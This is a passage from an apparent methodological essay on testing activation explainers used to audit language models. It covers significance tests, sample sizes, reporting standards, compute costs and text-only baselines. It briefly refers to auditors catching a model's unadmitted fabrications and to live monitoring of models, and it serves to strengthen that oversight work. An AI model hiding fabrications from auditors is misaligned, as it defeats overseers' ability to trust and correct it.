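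To compare the explainer with the text-only model, the tester instead decides at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' results. If several questions concern the same source text, the tester should swap the results for all of them together. Li and colleagues used a related method, McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. They also made the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grew. This matters for recall by concept, because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

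Showing a small benefit over the text takes more than 200 vectors. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, a test needs about 620 vectors to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

### What a published explanation should report

Readers usually see only a few explanations, in a paper or a system card. When researchers use an explanation as evidence, they should report at least:

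- the exact prompt, the layer, the token positions and the number of activations
- how many explanations they generated and read, and how they chose the ones they quote
- the explainer's outputs for the same prompt without a vector and with several matched replacement vectors
- the answer of a capable model that read only the source text
- the evidence for each important claim, whether from the source text, a probe or an experiment that changed the activation, or a statement that there is none
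- the explainer's results on the tests relevant to the claim, with sample sizes, confidence intervals and the share of questions it left unanswered
- which model the explainer started from and which saved version of it they used.

The number of explanations matters because a long search will turn up striking explanations by chance. In Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word test, up to 2.8% of explanations named another version's word. At that rate, an auditor who reads 1,000 explanations could find 28 that name the wrong word.

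A higher overall score can hide a drop in the share of questions an explainer answers. Over four rounds of preference training, the overall score of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen inverter rose from 0.389 to 0.624, while its answer rate fell from 97% to 89%.

A test result for one saved version of an explainer may not apply to a later one, because more training doesn't improve everything. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could bring out a model's latent knowledge, identify whether a hint had misled it, and catch a fabrication it hadn't admitted. The NLAs' scores all improved early in training, but extended training lowered some of the auditing scores.

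### The cost

The swapped-vector and question-only tests, including the full permutation test, require about 2,200 explanations for 200 vectors. Anthropic's released NLAs write about 130 tokens per explanation, so the total is under 300,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated about 2,000 times as many explanations for one study.

Measuring whether explanations help an auditor requires questions with known answers. In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 per investigation, and each investigation yields up to four claims. Two hundred claims would therefore take at least 50 investigations and cost $50 to $100, or somewhat more after filtering. A cheaper investigating model can cut the cost by more than 90% without making the labels less valid.

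Tests that use planted facts or randomized targets take more compute because they involve training. Training a second activation oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 10 processor-hours, while a second NLA for Gemma 3 27B would add 576. The explainer's developers should run these tests, but only if they or their users want to make claims about what the target learned. They could use a smaller model from the same family, although the result might not hold for the larger one. Building an explainer often takes a lot of compute anyway. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing a similar tool, Oracle Lens, takes 2,000 to 4,000 processor-hours for a single layer, so 100 processor-hours of testing would add at most 5%.

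For live monitoring, rerunning every explanation with other vectors would be too slow. Auditors can instead test a random sample, plus any explanation they act on. They can also explain fewer positions. On three of Torrielli and colleagues' four datasets, explaining only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, kept 95.8% of the success rate of explaining every position. An auditor could explain those positions and rerun each one 19 times with the compute needed to explain every position once.

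### Whether matching the text is too harsh a standard

A capable enough language model that sees only the text could in principle match any explainer, so an accurate explainer might fail the text-only test just because someone released a better language model. The explainer might still be useful, for example to show at which layer a piece of information appears.

That is a good reason not to reject an explainer for doing only as well as a text reader. The explainer in the 200-vector case does read its vectors, and researchers could use it to study what an activation contains. But an auditor who already has the transcript needs evidence that the explanations add something, and a tie doesn't provide it. Agreement between an explainer and a text reader is also weak evidence that either is right, because an explainer that recovers the text and reasons from it will tend to make the same mistakes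 as the reader.

The baseline should also be weaker where explainers are most needed. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that do much of their reasoning internally instead of writing it out. A text-only reader would see little of that reasoning, so an explainer that read the activations well could beat it more easily.

The comparison with a text-only baseline has to be fair. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a language model that saw only the words at the recorded position correctly answered none of 181 questions about why the target changed course. When it also saw the user's prompt, it got 51 right. The short text is the right baseline for testing whether an activation contains more than the words at its position, but an auditor needs to compare the explainer with the best available reader of the whole transcript. The explainer also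 needs enough input, and Bauer and colleagues recommend giving an oracle at least 20 activations in such comparisons.

An explainer that fails on one task may still succeed on another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a prompt edit isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the target can make the edit and see the result. Catching a hidden fabrication, as in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, is closer to what auditors need. An explainer that failed on CHIVE could still prove useful for this if auditors caught more fabrications with the transcript and the explainer's output than with the transcript alone.
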